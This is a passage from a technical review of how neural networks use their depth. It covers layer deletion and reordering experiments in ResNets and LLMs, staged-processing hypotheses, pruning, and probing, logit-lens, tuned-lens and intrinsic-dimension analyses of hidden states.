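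For a more direct test, Kramer (2026), in *Review Residuals*, trained transformers on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, with a gate $r$ that depends on both the current state $h$ and the proposed update $u$. One version used the highway form, $(1-r)h + ru$, with $r$ near 0.5 at the start, and failed beyond about 20 layers. With 40 and 48 sublayers, the loss stalled near 6.0 regardless of the random seed or learning rate. The cause is the product of scaling factors that He and colleagues had derived ten years earlier. Each sublayer multiplies the state by about 0.5, and $0.5^{40}$ is about one part in a trillion. The test does not rule out highway gates that start almost closed, as the original ones did.

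The other version kept the shortcut unscaled and gated only the update, $h + ru$. It trained at every depth Kramer tried. Such a gate can suppress unhelpful updates, so it should help if ordinary transformers make many of them. Kramer compared it with standard residual models, widened to have the same number of weights. At 60 million parameters, the standard model had a slightly lower validation loss (1.6805 against 1.6891). At 590 million, the gated model was ahead (1.4795 against 1.4901), and at about 1 billion the gap was 0.016, just short of statistical significance.

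A gain of about 1% makes it unlikely that standard layers at this scale constantly add harmful updates, at least on such simple text. Kramer expects the advantage to keep growing with size, but only the two largest models support that trend, and he trained every model on a small budget. He also measured only the loss, so we can't tell whether the gates helped by closing on useless updates or by rescaling all updates.

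## What happens when layers are deleted or reordered

A residual network still runs with one of its blocks deleted, because the shortcut carries the state on to the next block. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, used this to test how much a trained network depends on each block. Their main network had 110 layers in 54 blocks and classified CIFAR-10 images. For comparison, they trained a plain 15-layer network based on the earlier VGG design, with 128 channels in every layer so that the remaining layers would still fit together after a deletion. They did not retrain either network after changing it.

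Deleting any one layer of the plain network reduced its accuracy to chance, an error of about 90% on ten classes. In the residual network, deleting one block made no noticeable difference unless it was one of the few that reduce the image resolution, in which case the error rose modestly. A 200-layer residual network for ImageNet gave similar results.

Veit and colleagues also deleted several random blocks at once and, in a separate test, swapped random pairs of blocks. The error rose smoothly as they deleted or swapped more blocks. Deleting 10 of the 54 blocks raised the error from 6.1% to around 20%, and deleting 20 severely reduced performance.

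### Counting the paths

To explain this resilience, Veit and colleagues wrote out everything that a residual network computes. For three blocks $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ and an input $y_0$, the output is

$$y_3 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\bigl(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\bigr) + f_3\Bigl(y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\bigl(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

At each block, a signal can go through the block or around it, so three blocks give $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ paths. One path avoids every block, three go through one block, three go through two, and one goes through all of them. A network with $n$ blocks has $2^n$ paths. Deleting the second block leaves

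$$y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_3\bigl(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\bigr)$$

and four paths. A plain network has only one path, and every deletion breaks it.

On this reading, a residual network behaves like an ensemble, a group of models that make a prediction jointly and can lose a few members without much harm. The 54-block network has $2^{54}$ paths, and $2^{44}$ of them survive the deletion of ten blocks. That is about one in a thousand (the paper's figure of one in a million is a slip). Short paths survive much more often than long ones. If someone deletes $d$ of $n$ blocks, the share of paths of length $x$ that remain is

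$$\binom{n-d}{x} \Big/ \binom{n}{x}$$

Deleting ten of 54 blocks leaves intact 34% of the paths that pass through five blocks, 1.5% of those that pass through 17, and 0.035% of those that pass through 27, the average path length.

The short paths also matter most in training. Veit and colleagues sampled single paths and measured the gradient that reached the input along each. They estimated that almost all of it came through paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which are 0.45% of all paths. They retrained the network with just 23 randomly chosen blocks active in each batch, which kept the paths about that short. Its error was 5.96%, not significantly different from the 6.10% of the network trained with all blocks active.

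However, the paths are not separate models. Three blocks give eight paths, but the equation has only four terms because the blocks are nonlinear and their outputs do not split into one part per path. Veit and colleagues accept that residual networks are not strict ensembles, so "ensemble" here describes how the network responds to damage.

*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) offered further support using a shallow network with several parallel residual branches in each block. With 14 layers and ten branches per block, its error on CIFAR-10 was 6.42%. Two 110-layer residual networks with the same number of weights had errors of 6.61% and 6.37%. An eight-layer version with 23 branches did worse, at 7.37%, so the task needed some depth but far fewer than 110 layers. These results don't show how the deep network uses its layers, since two networks can reach the same accuracy in different ways.

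### Refining one estimate

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) point out in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* that the ensemble reading does not explain why a block still works when the combination of blocks before it changes. They divide the network into stages wherever the resolution changes, and suggest that all blocks in a stage estimate the same features. The first block produces a rough estimate, and the later ones improve it. Deleting a block therefore gives the next one a slightly worse version of a familiar input. The features change between stages, which would explain why Veit and colleagues saw more damage from deleting the blocks that reduce the resolution.

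Greff and colleagues expressed the idea as an equation. If $a_i^k$ is the value of feature $i$ after block $k$, and $A_i$ is the value it is converging on, the estimate should be right on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[a_i^k - A_i\right] = 0$$

They checked this on 5,000 images with a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. In the first three of its four stages, the average error was close to zero, and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. In the last stage, the blocks underestimated the final values.

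This evidence is weaker than it looks, because blocks that added unrelated things would produce the same pattern. If the last output of a stage is used as an estimate of $A_i$, the error after block $k$ is minus the sum of the remaining updates. That sum averages zero whenever the updates do, and it tends to shrink as fewer updates remain.

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, tied refinement to the training loss instead. When the updates $F_j$ are small, the loss at the end of the network is approximately

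$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \sum_{j=i}^{L-1} F_j(h_j)\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_j)}{\partial h_j}$$

Training can lower this loss by making the products negative, so that each block moves the state slightly in a direction that reduces the loss. In trained networks, the cosine between update and gradient was negative for every block, and in the deeper networks it was most negative in the later blocks. For the last block of a 110-layer network it was about −0.1, so most of that update was at right angles to the gradient. An ensemble member that improved the prediction would also have a negative cosine, so the sign alone is not evidence for refinement over an ensemble.

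In two networks without convolutions on the main path between stages, the first block's update was up to twice as long as the state it was added to, and the later updates were much smaller. Deleting the first block ruined the network's performance, while deleting most of the later ones had little effect. Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that the early blocks build a new representation and the later ones refine it. The contrast was weaker in the standard 110-layer network, where convolutions between the stages partly rebuild the representation.

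### Experiments that separate the two readings

Both readings are consistent with the deletion results, so telling them apart requires other changes to the network, such as repeating a block. If a block refines an estimate, applying it a second time should improve the estimate further, or at least not make it worse. The ensemble reading gives no reason to expect an improvement.

Jastrzębski and colleagues ran the last block of their 110-layer network for 20 extra steps. The state grew out of control until they scaled down the block's output. With the scaling, training loss fell from 0.0012 to 0.001, but test loss rose. Accuracy improved from 43% to 53% on the test images that the network had almost classified the other way, but there were only 51 of these on average, so the gain was about five images out of 10,000.

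They also trained networks in which the later blocks of each stage shared one set of weights, which should work if every block applies the same refinement. Sharing the weights alone worked badly. When each step had its own normalisation, the shared 110-layer network had a test error of 6.62% on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.99% for an ordinary 38-layer network with about as many weights and 6.13% for the ordinary 110-layer network. Reusing the same weights therefore helps somewhat, but separate blocks learn something that one repeated block does not.

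Running several blocks in parallel on the same input is another way to separate the readings. If the blocks contribute independently, the sum of their outputs should still be useful. But parallel blocks cannot take account of one another's corrections, which matters if each block normally fixes errors left by earlier ones. Researchers have since tried both repeating blocks and running them in parallel in language models.

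### Deleting and swapping layers in language models

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Lee and colleagues deleted each layer in turn from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, and also swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. The models had between 12 and 48 layers and up to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers deleted a layer by setting its updates to zero. They compared the modified and original models on text from a large public collection, without retraining.

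Models with a layer deleted or two neighbouring layers swapped kept 72 to 95% of their original next-token prediction accuracy. Changes in the middle of the network did the least damage, and swapping two neighbours there did less damage than deleting a layer. A swap keeps both layers' updates but computes them from slightly different inputs, so some of these middle layers depend little on their exact order.

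Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic in every model, spreading the predicted probability over many tokens. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding, since it converts the embedding vector into the form that the other layers use. Swapping the last two layers was similarly harmful in some models, but GPT-2's predictions mostly stayed the same.

### Four proposed stages

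These differences led Lad and colleagues to propose that a language model works in four stages. Their evidence came from 16 models, which in a later revision of the paper included Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters.

In the first stage, detokenisation, the model combines neighbouring tokens into words and names. Attention heads in the early layers put much of their weight on nearby tokens, and this share falls with depth. One head in an early layer of Pythia 2.8B joins the pieces of long words such as "shenanigans". The last piece attends most strongly to the first piece, but only when the final tokens form one word.

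The second stage is feature engineering, in which the layers build features of meaning. Lad and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a word had the same sense in two sentences, for example "bank" in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. At the same depth, reading the hidden state through the model's unembedding (the logit lens) still gave very uncertain predictions, so the probe could recover the word's meaning before the model's next-token prediction became confident.

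From about the midpoint, prediction ensembling turns the features into candidate next tokens. The evidence is a type of MLP neuron whose output strongly raises the scores of a small set of tokens. These prediction neurons first appear around the midpoint and are most common at about 85% of the depth. The logit-lens predictions approach the final ones fastest where these neurons become more common. In a test of whether the next token would end in "-ing", probes that combined several prediction neurons beat any probe that used only one. This is evidence that the neurons carry complementary information, but it doesn't show whether the model combines them as the probes do.

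The final stage is residual sharpening, in which the last layers suppress unlikely tokens. Suppression neurons, which strongly lower the scores of particular tokens, outnumber prediction neurons there, and the MLP updates grow longer. Lad and colleagues tested this stage by running each layer in a group of five twice in a row. Doing this in the second half of the network made the final predictions more certain. Repeating layers at 80 to 90% of the depth also improved benchmark scores, as one would expect if these layers refine a prediction.

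The boundaries between the stages are approximate. Lad and colleagues say that one layer may contribute to several stages and that individual tokens may go through the stages differently. A later experiment supports only part of the scheme. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models of up to 14 billion parameters short stories about families and asked how two people were related. About two-thirds of the way through the layers, the logit lens began to give family relations a high probability, as the four stages would suggest. But in the final layers of almost all the models, that probability dipped and the prediction became less certain. Curth and colleagues suggest that the last layers may be adjusting the model's confidence, which is different from sharpening. They also mention a rival 2025 proposal with three stages: mixing context,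 compressing it and refining the result.

### Skipping, reversing and running layers in parallel

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, made larger changes to the middle of a model. Their main language model was Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. They kept its weights fixed and tested it on five benchmarks, scaling each score so that 0 matched guessing and 1 matched the full model. The table ranks the changes by how much they reduced performance.

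| Change to the middle layers | Damage |
|---|---|
| Run in parallel, average the outputs, repeat the step three times | least |
| Run in a random order | second least |
| Run in reverse order | third |
| Run in parallel once and average the outputs | fourth |
| Skip | fifth |
| Replace all of them with copies of the central layer | most |

Running the layers in the wrong order did less damage than leaving them out, so their updates were useful even when computed from unfamiliar inputs.

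Replacing the group with copies of its central layer did more damage than skipping the group, which is evidence against a simple version of refinement where every middle layer makes the same kind of correction. Sun and colleagues found that the repeated updates pushed the hidden states away from those that the later layers normally receive. They also repeated layers of Llama 2 7B two or three times, but this did not improve on the unmodified model. Lad and colleagues got an improvement by repeating layers near the end, so refinement may describe the late layers better than the middle ones.

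The parallel results seem to favour the view that layers contribute independently, since running several layers on the same early state still worked better than skipping them. Repeating the parallel step improved results further. Sun and colleagues had expected this improvement if some layers contribute only when an earlier layer has supplied the right input, as a painter who specialises in wheels might wait until someone has painted the car.

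Averaging complicates this explanation. If the outputs of $M$ parallel layers include the state $h$ that each residual connection carries, their average is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(h + u_i) = h + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}u_i$$

so the total update shrinks by a factor of $M$. Repeating the step adds some of the missing length back. The best number of repetitions rose roughly in proportion to $M$, as it would if restoring the length were the main benefit. Adding the updates instead of averaging them would help to separate the two explanations.

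Deleting or reordering layers affected Mistral 7B much as it did Llama 2, but Pythia 6.9B's performance suffered more, especially when layers were reordered. In 2025 Csordás and colleagues studied newer models and found that nearly all layers mattered for the current token, but that the computations in the second half depended little on one another, even though the layers run in sequence.

### Mathematics suffers first

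Most of the changes lowered scores furthest on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, and ARC, a set of school science questions. Scores fell less on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which test common sense and the interpretation of pronouns. Running layers in parallel caused a gradual decline on every benchmark except GSM8K.

One GSM8K problem asks for the total cost of three sets of clothes. With a few middle layers run in parallel, Llama 2 7B still set up the right calculations but made an arithmetic error, giving 42 × 3 as 142. Its total was $192.50, while the full model correctly answered $243. Sun and colleagues took the benchmark results as evidence that layer order matters more for reasoning tasks than for tasks that depend mainly on meaning. One example cannot show how often arithmetic errors cause the wrong answers. GSM8K also differs from the other tests in format as well as subject, because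 it requires a long written answer.

This matters for pruning, in which engineers permanently delete layers to make a model faster. Curth and colleagues cite *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), among other works, for the finding that models can lose some layers without a large drop in performance. Sun and colleagues describe another 2024 pruning study, by Kim and colleagues, which removed whole layers and then retrained the rest with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices. The pruned models ran faster and did nearly as well on standard measures. But even after retraining, they were worse at answering factual questions and writing long responses, so pruning can damage knowledge as well as mathematical ability.

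The result also depended on the measure in Kim and colleagues' study. In models with more than 5 billion parameters, removing individual attention and MLP sublayers gave better task scores than removing whole layers, but worse predictions of ordinary text.

Sun and colleagues skipped layers of Llama 2 7B and then trained it on ARC questions. The training improved the results when they had skipped fewer than 30% of the layers, but made them worse when they had skipped more.

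### Why a harmless deletion does not show an idle layer

Deleting a layer can leave accuracy unchanged even if the layer contributes to every answer. Suppose the correct token is 1 point behind its closest competitor before two layers run, and each layer raises its score by 2, so it finishes 3 points ahead. Deleting either layer reduces the lead to 1 and leaves the answer unchanged, but deleting both makes the model wrong. A test that deletes one layer at a time and measures only accuracy would classify both as unnecessary. KL divergence would reflect the smaller lead, but it wouldn't show that either layer alone is enough to keep the answer correct.

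If later components compensate for a deleted layer, the measured damage is the layer's contribution minus what those components restore. The damage may therefore be close to zero even if the layer contributes a lot in the intact model.

A model may also do well without a layer because the test is too easy to require it. The highway networks, for example, had more idle layers on the easier image task. In the family stories, Curth and colleagues varied the difficulty by changing the number of relations the model had to combine. In several of the larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, answers to the easier stories began to appear several layers earlier than answers to the harder ones. Most of the smaller models showed little difference. Curth and colleagues did not delete any layers, but their result suggests that a model could lose layers and still answer the easy stories correctly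 while failing on the hard ones.

This partly conflicts with *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, which found no systematic link between difficulty and the share of their depth that models used. That study compared whole benchmarks and averaged over all of each answer's tokens, many of which are easy to predict even in a hard problem. It also lists the instability of its measures as a limitation. The controlled stories are better suited to detecting an effect of difficulty, though they cover only one narrow task.

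Small errors can also accumulate over a long answer. Suppose a deletion leaves the model's preferred token unchanged 95% of the time, and changes at different positions are independent. The chance that 20 tokens in a row stay the same is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. At 72%, the lower end of the range Lad and colleagues reported, the chance is about one in 700. Many changes will be harmless, such as replacing one word with a synonym, but a single wrong digit in a calculation can make the final answer wrong. A benchmark that scores only one token per question would miss this error.

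## What can be read from the hidden state partway through

Deleting a layer shows how much the output depends on it, but not what the hidden state contained when it reached that layer. To find out, researchers have trained classifiers on the hidden states of middle layers, turned intermediate hidden states into next-token predictions, and measured the shape of the point cloud formed by the hidden states of many texts.

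### Probing BERT for grammar and meaning

Older language software usually worked as a pipeline. It tagged each word's part of speech, then parsed the sentence, then worked out who did what to whom and which words referred to the same thing. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, tested whether the layers of BERT follow the same order. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. It was trained to fill in missing words, and its attention covers tokens both before and after the current one.

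Tenney and colleagues kept BERT's weights fixed and trained small classifiers for eight labelling tasks. Each classifier received only the vectors of the words it had to label. To decide whether "Mary" and "she" refer to the same person, for example, it received the vectors of those two words, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT.

To locate each task by depth, they first let the classifier read a weighted sum of all layers:

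$$h_i = \gamma \sum_{l=0}^{L} s_l\, h_i^{(l)}$$

The weights $s_l$ are positive and add up to one, and training sets them together with the classifier. The sum $\sum_l l\,s_l$ is then the average layer on which the classifier draws. For the second measure, they trained a series of classifiers. The first saw only the embeddings, the next saw the embeddings and layer 1, and so on. If $\Delta_l$ is the gain in score from adding layer $l$, the expected layer is

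$$\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L} l\,\Delta_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{L} \Delta_l}$$

If adding layer 1 raises a classifier's score from 80 to 86, adding layer 2 raises it to 90, and later layers don't raise it further, the expected layer is (1 × 6 + 2 × 4) / 10, or 1.4. This average weights each layer by its gain, which is important in a network with residual connections because a classifier that reads only layer 20 may succeed by using information that layer 3 added.

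In BERT-large, which has 24 layers, both measures gave the same order as the old pipeline. Parts of speech came first, then phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally coreference (which words refer to the same thing). The 12-layer version showed the same order at about the same relative depths.

The two measures did not agree on the layers. For many tasks, the gains were largest in layers 1 to 7, while the weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the difference to the mix of easy and hard examples. Simple cues settle most cases early, but the hard ones need later layers. The embeddings alone were enough to get 89% of part-of-speech tags right. Some tasks had no clear location. For relations between entities, for example, the weights were almost the same for every layer.

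Individual sentences could also depart from the average order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the early-layer classifiers labelled "toronto" as a place. After the semantic-role classifiers identified it as the thing being smoked, the label changed to organisation, meaning the sports team. Each layer's label comes from a separately trained classifier, so the change may partly reflect differences in what the classifiers learned.

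Probes find what can be decoded from the hidden state, which may differ from what the model uses. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend combining probes with studies of behaviour. The order they found is evidence about when a simple classifier can extract each kind of information. It doesn't show that BERT computes coreference from the grammar it has already worked out. Testing that would require changing the grammatical information and observing what happens to coreference.

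### Turning an unfinished state into a prediction

The logit lens needs no labels and no training. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, credit it to the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who applied it to GPT-2 in 2020. It treats a hidden state from the middle of the network as if it were the last one:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)$$

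where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The model's actual logits are

$$W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\Bigl(h_l + \sum_{k=l}^{L-1}(a_k + m_k)\Bigr)$$

so the logit lens amounts to setting all later updates to zero.

One of the 2020 examples used the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, and a passage containing "We train GPT-3, an aut", where the model has to complete the last word. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so before the first layer the lens mostly returns the input token. After the first layer, that token is usually no longer the top prediction. The readouts of the lowest layers are sometimes nonsense and sometimes shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech. At a higher layer, one guess was "oreceptor", which would make "autoreceptor". The prediction later changed to the correct ending, "oregressive". Across the passage, the model's final prediction was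 usually among the leading candidates by the middle layers, and the later layers mostly changed the candidates' order and probabilities.

This readout is meaningful because the hidden state is a running sum. Apart from a difference in normalisation, the lens shows the part of each final score that is already in the sum, though later layers may cancel some of it. In a model with RMSNorm, the different divisor changes how concentrated the probabilities are but not the ranking of the tokens.

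This does not explain why the partial scores look like sensible guesses. A model could write everything along other directions and convert it into output directions in the last layer. Nostalgebraist suggested two reasons why GPT-2 does not. First, a residual connection keeps the same coordinates from layer to layer unless training changes them. Second, weight decay penalises the squares of the weights, so it favours many small changes over one large one. The penalty for a single change of size 4 is 16, while the total penalty for four changes of size 1 is 4.

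### Where the logit lens fails

Because the lens sets later updates to zero, it misses information that later layers copy from other positions. In another of the 2020 prompts, the first sentence used "plasma" for a state of matter, and the second broke off after "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but at the last position the word ranked far down the list until the last few layers. At the position of the first "plasma", the word stayed unusually high in the readouts of later layers. The model probably kept the word there and used attention to copy it to the last position only in the late layers, which a readout of the last position cannot show. The lens is also limited to single vocabulary tokens, so it cannot directly show that a word is the subject of its sentence.

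The lens worked less well on other models. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even in an extended version that kept the model's last layer. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers.

Belrose and colleagues also measured whether the readouts are biased toward certain tokens. They averaged the predicted probabilities over a large set of texts, once for a middle layer and once for the final layer, and computed the KL divergence between the two averages. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, it was around 4 to 5 bits for most layers. A divergence of 4 bits means that the readout gives a typical token one-sixteenth of the average probability it has in the final output. For comparison, the divergence between the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters,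 was 0.0068 bits. Because the middle-layer readout is so consistently biased, it is hard to treat it as the model's provisional prediction.

One possible explanation is that later layers add something to the hidden state on every text, so a state without those additions is unlike those the unembedding normally receives. The coordinates may also drift between layers. In Pythia 12B, how entries of the hidden state vary together changes gradually with depth, although layer 4 introduces two entries with very large variation that dominate the comparison between layers.

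### Fitting a map for each layer

The tuned lens corrects for both problems. It adds a learned matrix and a learned offset for each layer before applying the logit lens:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

Suppose the hidden state has two entries, and the unembedding uses the first as the score for " Paris" and the second as the score for " Rome". Applying the unembedding directly to a middle-layer state of (1, 3) then gives " Rome". If later layers add (4, 0) on every text, training can set the offset $b_l$ to (4, 0), which gives (5, 3) and therefore " Paris". If the middle layer instead stores the two scores in swapped entries, training can set $A_l$ to swap them back.

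Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_{\text{final}} \,\Vert\, p_{\text{lens},\,l}\bigr)\bigr]$$

where $p_{\text{final}}$ is the model's own output for the text and $p_{\text{lens},\,l}$ is the readout at layer $l$. The target is what the model predicts, not the word that actually came next. Belrose and colleagues chose it so that the map has no incentive to learn more about language than the model itself has learned. Each map starts as the identity, which makes it equal to the logit lens, and trains for only 250 steps.

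The tuned lens had much lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) than the logit lens in all the model families that Belrose and colleagues tested, which went up to 20 billion parameters. It also had much less of the systematic bias. They then used both lenses to find the layer after which the top answer to a question stops changing. If the readouts track real progress, questions that the model learned later in training should also settle in later layers. With the tuned lens, how late a question was learned and how late it settled were positively correlated on all 11 tasks reported. The correlation was higher than with the logit lens on eight tasks and lower on three. The tuned lens had its largest advantage on a task about whether two questions mean the same thing, where its correlation was 0.585 and the logit lens's was −0.340.

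Belrose and colleagues found some evidence that the tuned lens relies on directions that also matter to the model's output. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they searched for the directions whose removal changed the lens's readout most, then removed each from the model's own hidden state by setting the component along it to its average value. Directions with more influence on the readout also tended to have more influence on the final output (rank correlation 0.89). In a second test, on Pythia 160M, they replaced the most influential components with those from another text and compared how the readout and the final output changed. The two changes were more similar at later layers, and somewhat more similar for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

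These tests only partly answer the objection to probing. They show that the model's output depends on the directions the lens reads, but not that the later layers convert those directions straight into words, as the map does.

The readouts can still contain information that the output lacks. When the example answers in a prompt were wrong, predictions from a middle layer were more accurate than the final ones in most of the models and tasks that Belrose and colleagues tried. The sequence of readouts also helped to detect prompt injections, which are texts written to override a model's instructions. Detection was perfect or nearly perfect on five of nine tasks. However, a simpler method did just as well on those five by measuring how unusual the hidden state was at one middle layer, so much of the signal was available without translating the hidden state into words.

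### The objection that the tuned lens skips ahead

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) argues that the tuned lens's training objective rewards correlation with the output, not a causal link to it. The paper reports that on prompts where the model works out an intermediate result without writing it, the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output.

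Because the tuned lens applies a learned map to the hidden state, it can do a step that the model does later. To complete "The capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands is", for example, a model might first represent "France" and later turn it into " Paris". If a direction for "France" often occurs with the output " Paris" in the training texts, a map that converts one into the other gets a lower loss. The readout would then be " Paris" at a layer where the hidden state contains only "France".

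Anthropic's researchers found the tuned lens less useful for inspecting internal computation than the logit lens or their own Jacobian lens, which measures how changes to a hidden state affect later outputs on average. They have an interest in the comparison because they are proposing an alternative, but their explanation follows from how the tuned lens is trained. The tuned lens gives the better estimate of the model's final output, but a researcher looking for intermediate steps should not rely on it alone. Even when a trained map can predict the answer from a given layer, the model may not have reached that answer yet.

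### The number of dimensions the states occupy

Geometric measures, such as intrinsic dimension, don't require choosing a vocabulary or a set of labels. A crumpled sheet of paper occupies three dimensions, but two numbers can locate any point on it, so its intrinsic dimension is 2. Similarly, hidden states with thousands of entries may vary in only a few independent ways.

The distances between points reveal this number. If points fill a $d$-dimensional region evenly, the number of neighbours within distance $r$ grows in proportion to $r^d$. To include twice as many neighbours, the distance must therefore grow by a factor of $2^{1/d}$. With $r_k$ for the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour, this gives approximately

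$$\frac{r_{2k}}{r_k} \approx 2^{1/d}, \qquad d \approx \frac{\ln 2}{\ln (r_{2k}/r_k)}$$

The ratio is 2 along a line, about 1.07 in 10 dimensions and about 1.035 in 20. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) used an estimator called GRIDE, which fits $d$ to the whole distribution of these ratios. They repeated the estimate for several values of $k$ and chose a range where it was stable, because noise distorts it at small distances and the region's curvature distorts it at large ones.

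Researchers measured the intrinsic dimension of hidden states in five models with 32 layers and 4,096 entries per hidden state: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B, OLMo 7B and OPT 6.7B. They used the hidden states of the last token in 20-token passages from books, Wikipedia and a mixed collection. The intrinsic dimension was in the tens, far below 4,096. In four of the models it rose to a peak that began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT the peak lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23.

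The peak depends on both training and meaningful text. It grew as Pythia trained. When the models processed the same words in random order, the dimension stayed low in every layer. The architecture alone is therefore unlikely to produce the peak.

Cheng and colleagues also trained probes on each layer. As the dimension rose, the probes got worse at recovering the passage's length and which words it contained. Probes for swapped words, out-of-place words and clauses in the wrong order reached their best accuracy, or close to it, in the layers where the dimension peaked, and mostly stayed at that level. In OPT, both the peak and these changes came in late layers. The BERT study found the same general progression from the surface of the text to grammar and meaning, but here the grammar and meaning probes levelled off in the same broad band of layers.

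An earlier study by Valeriani and colleagues, which included only one language model in a preliminary analysis, placed the information about meaning in a valley between two peaks. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the earlier study averaged the hidden states of all tokens and classified them by their nearest neighbours. If so, the choice of vectors to measure can change which phase seems to contain the meaning.

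Models whose peak began earlier also predicted text better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the start of the peak and the average prediction error. This is suggestive at most, because the 15 data points come from five models measured on three collections of text. The result for the height of the peak was not statistically significant. Cheng and Antonello (2024) report in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* that layers with higher intrinsic dimension also tend to predict people's brain responses to language better. They also found that the first of their two phases, in which the model composes the meaning of the text, takes up fewer layers as training continues. These results don't establish that the extra dimensions cause the better performance. Cheng and colleagues propose testing whether they do by removing layers or limiting their dimension.

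### Three phases on the way to the next token

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, used the tuned lens to compare neighbouring layers. They trained lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and wrote each map as the identity plus a correction, $(I + A_l)h_l + b_l$. For each layer, they found the hidden-state directions to which $A_l$ responds most strongly. They then scored how similar these sets of directions were between neighbouring layers, from 0 for sets at right angles to 1 for identical sets.

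The similarity rose through the first layers, stayed high for most of the network and fell near the end. Lombardo and colleagues divided this profile into three phases, which on average took up 19.8%, 59.0% and 21.2% of the depth. In the first, Seeding Multiplexing, the layers add several candidates for the next token along overlapping directions. In the second, Hoisting Overriding, one candidate becomes stronger relative to the others. In the third, Focal Convergence, the updates become up to ten times longer and add the winning candidate along the direction that the unembedding reads.

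In deeper models, most of the additional layers belonged to the middle phase. For each additional layer, the middle phase grew by 0.89 layers in the Qwen2.5 models and by 0.62 in the OLMo2 models, where the first phase also grew, by 0.26. Lombardo and colleagues conclude that deeper models use the extra layers mainly to choose between candidates.

They also found that the average update was nearly at right angles to the hidden state throughout. The absolute value of the cosine between the two was smallest in the middle phase in seven of the eight models and largest in the last phase in all eight. Because the absolute value drops the sign, the larger values at the end could come from updates that either strengthen or erase what is already in the hidden state.

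The measurements do not fully support the names of the phases. At layer 1, the lens's top token already matched the model's final prediction at about 20% of positions according to one passage of the paper, and at 28 to 33% according to another. But a linear map can learn common word pairs, such as "Obama" after "Barack", directly from the embedding, so these matches do not show that the first layer has prepared any candidates. The objection about skipping ahead also applies here, because the study relies on maps trained to match the output.

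The chosen directions show where the lens has to correct the hidden state, which is not the same as where the predictive information is. Information that already lies along an output direction passes through the identity part of the map, so the chosen directions leave it out. The lens should have less to correct near the end of the network, so the fall in similarity may partly reflect smaller corrections.

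The procedure places exactly one boundary in each half of the network, so it always returns three phases. Smooth curves with a single hump fit the profiles well, which supports the description of a rise, a plateau and a fall. However, the match between the lens and the final output improved continuously, without a jump at either boundary. Lombardo and colleagues state that their evidence is correlational and that they did not intervene on the models.

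### Where the boundaries fall

The table converts the layer ranges into shares of each network's depth.

| Study | Models | What marks the range | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenney and colleagues | BERT-large | largest gains in probe score | 4–29% |
| Tenney and colleagues | BERT-large | largest layer weights | 38–83% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Llama 3, Mistral, Pythia, OLMo | high intrinsic dimension | about 20–63% |
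| Cheng and colleagues | OPT | high intrinsic dimension | 53–72% |
| Lombardo and colleagues | Qwen2.5, OLMo2 | stable correction directions | 20–79% |

Two of the studies place a boundary at about 20% of the depth, but it marks different events. In the models Cheng and colleagues studied, the intrinsic dimension is still rising towards its maximum there. In those Lombardo and colleagues studied, the effective rank, roughly the number of directions across which the hidden states spread, has already peaked. The two quantities can peak at different depths because a curved sheet can extend in many directions while having few dimensions locally. The two studies also have no model in common, and models with the same number of layers can differ, with OPT entering its high-dimensional phase more than ten layers later.

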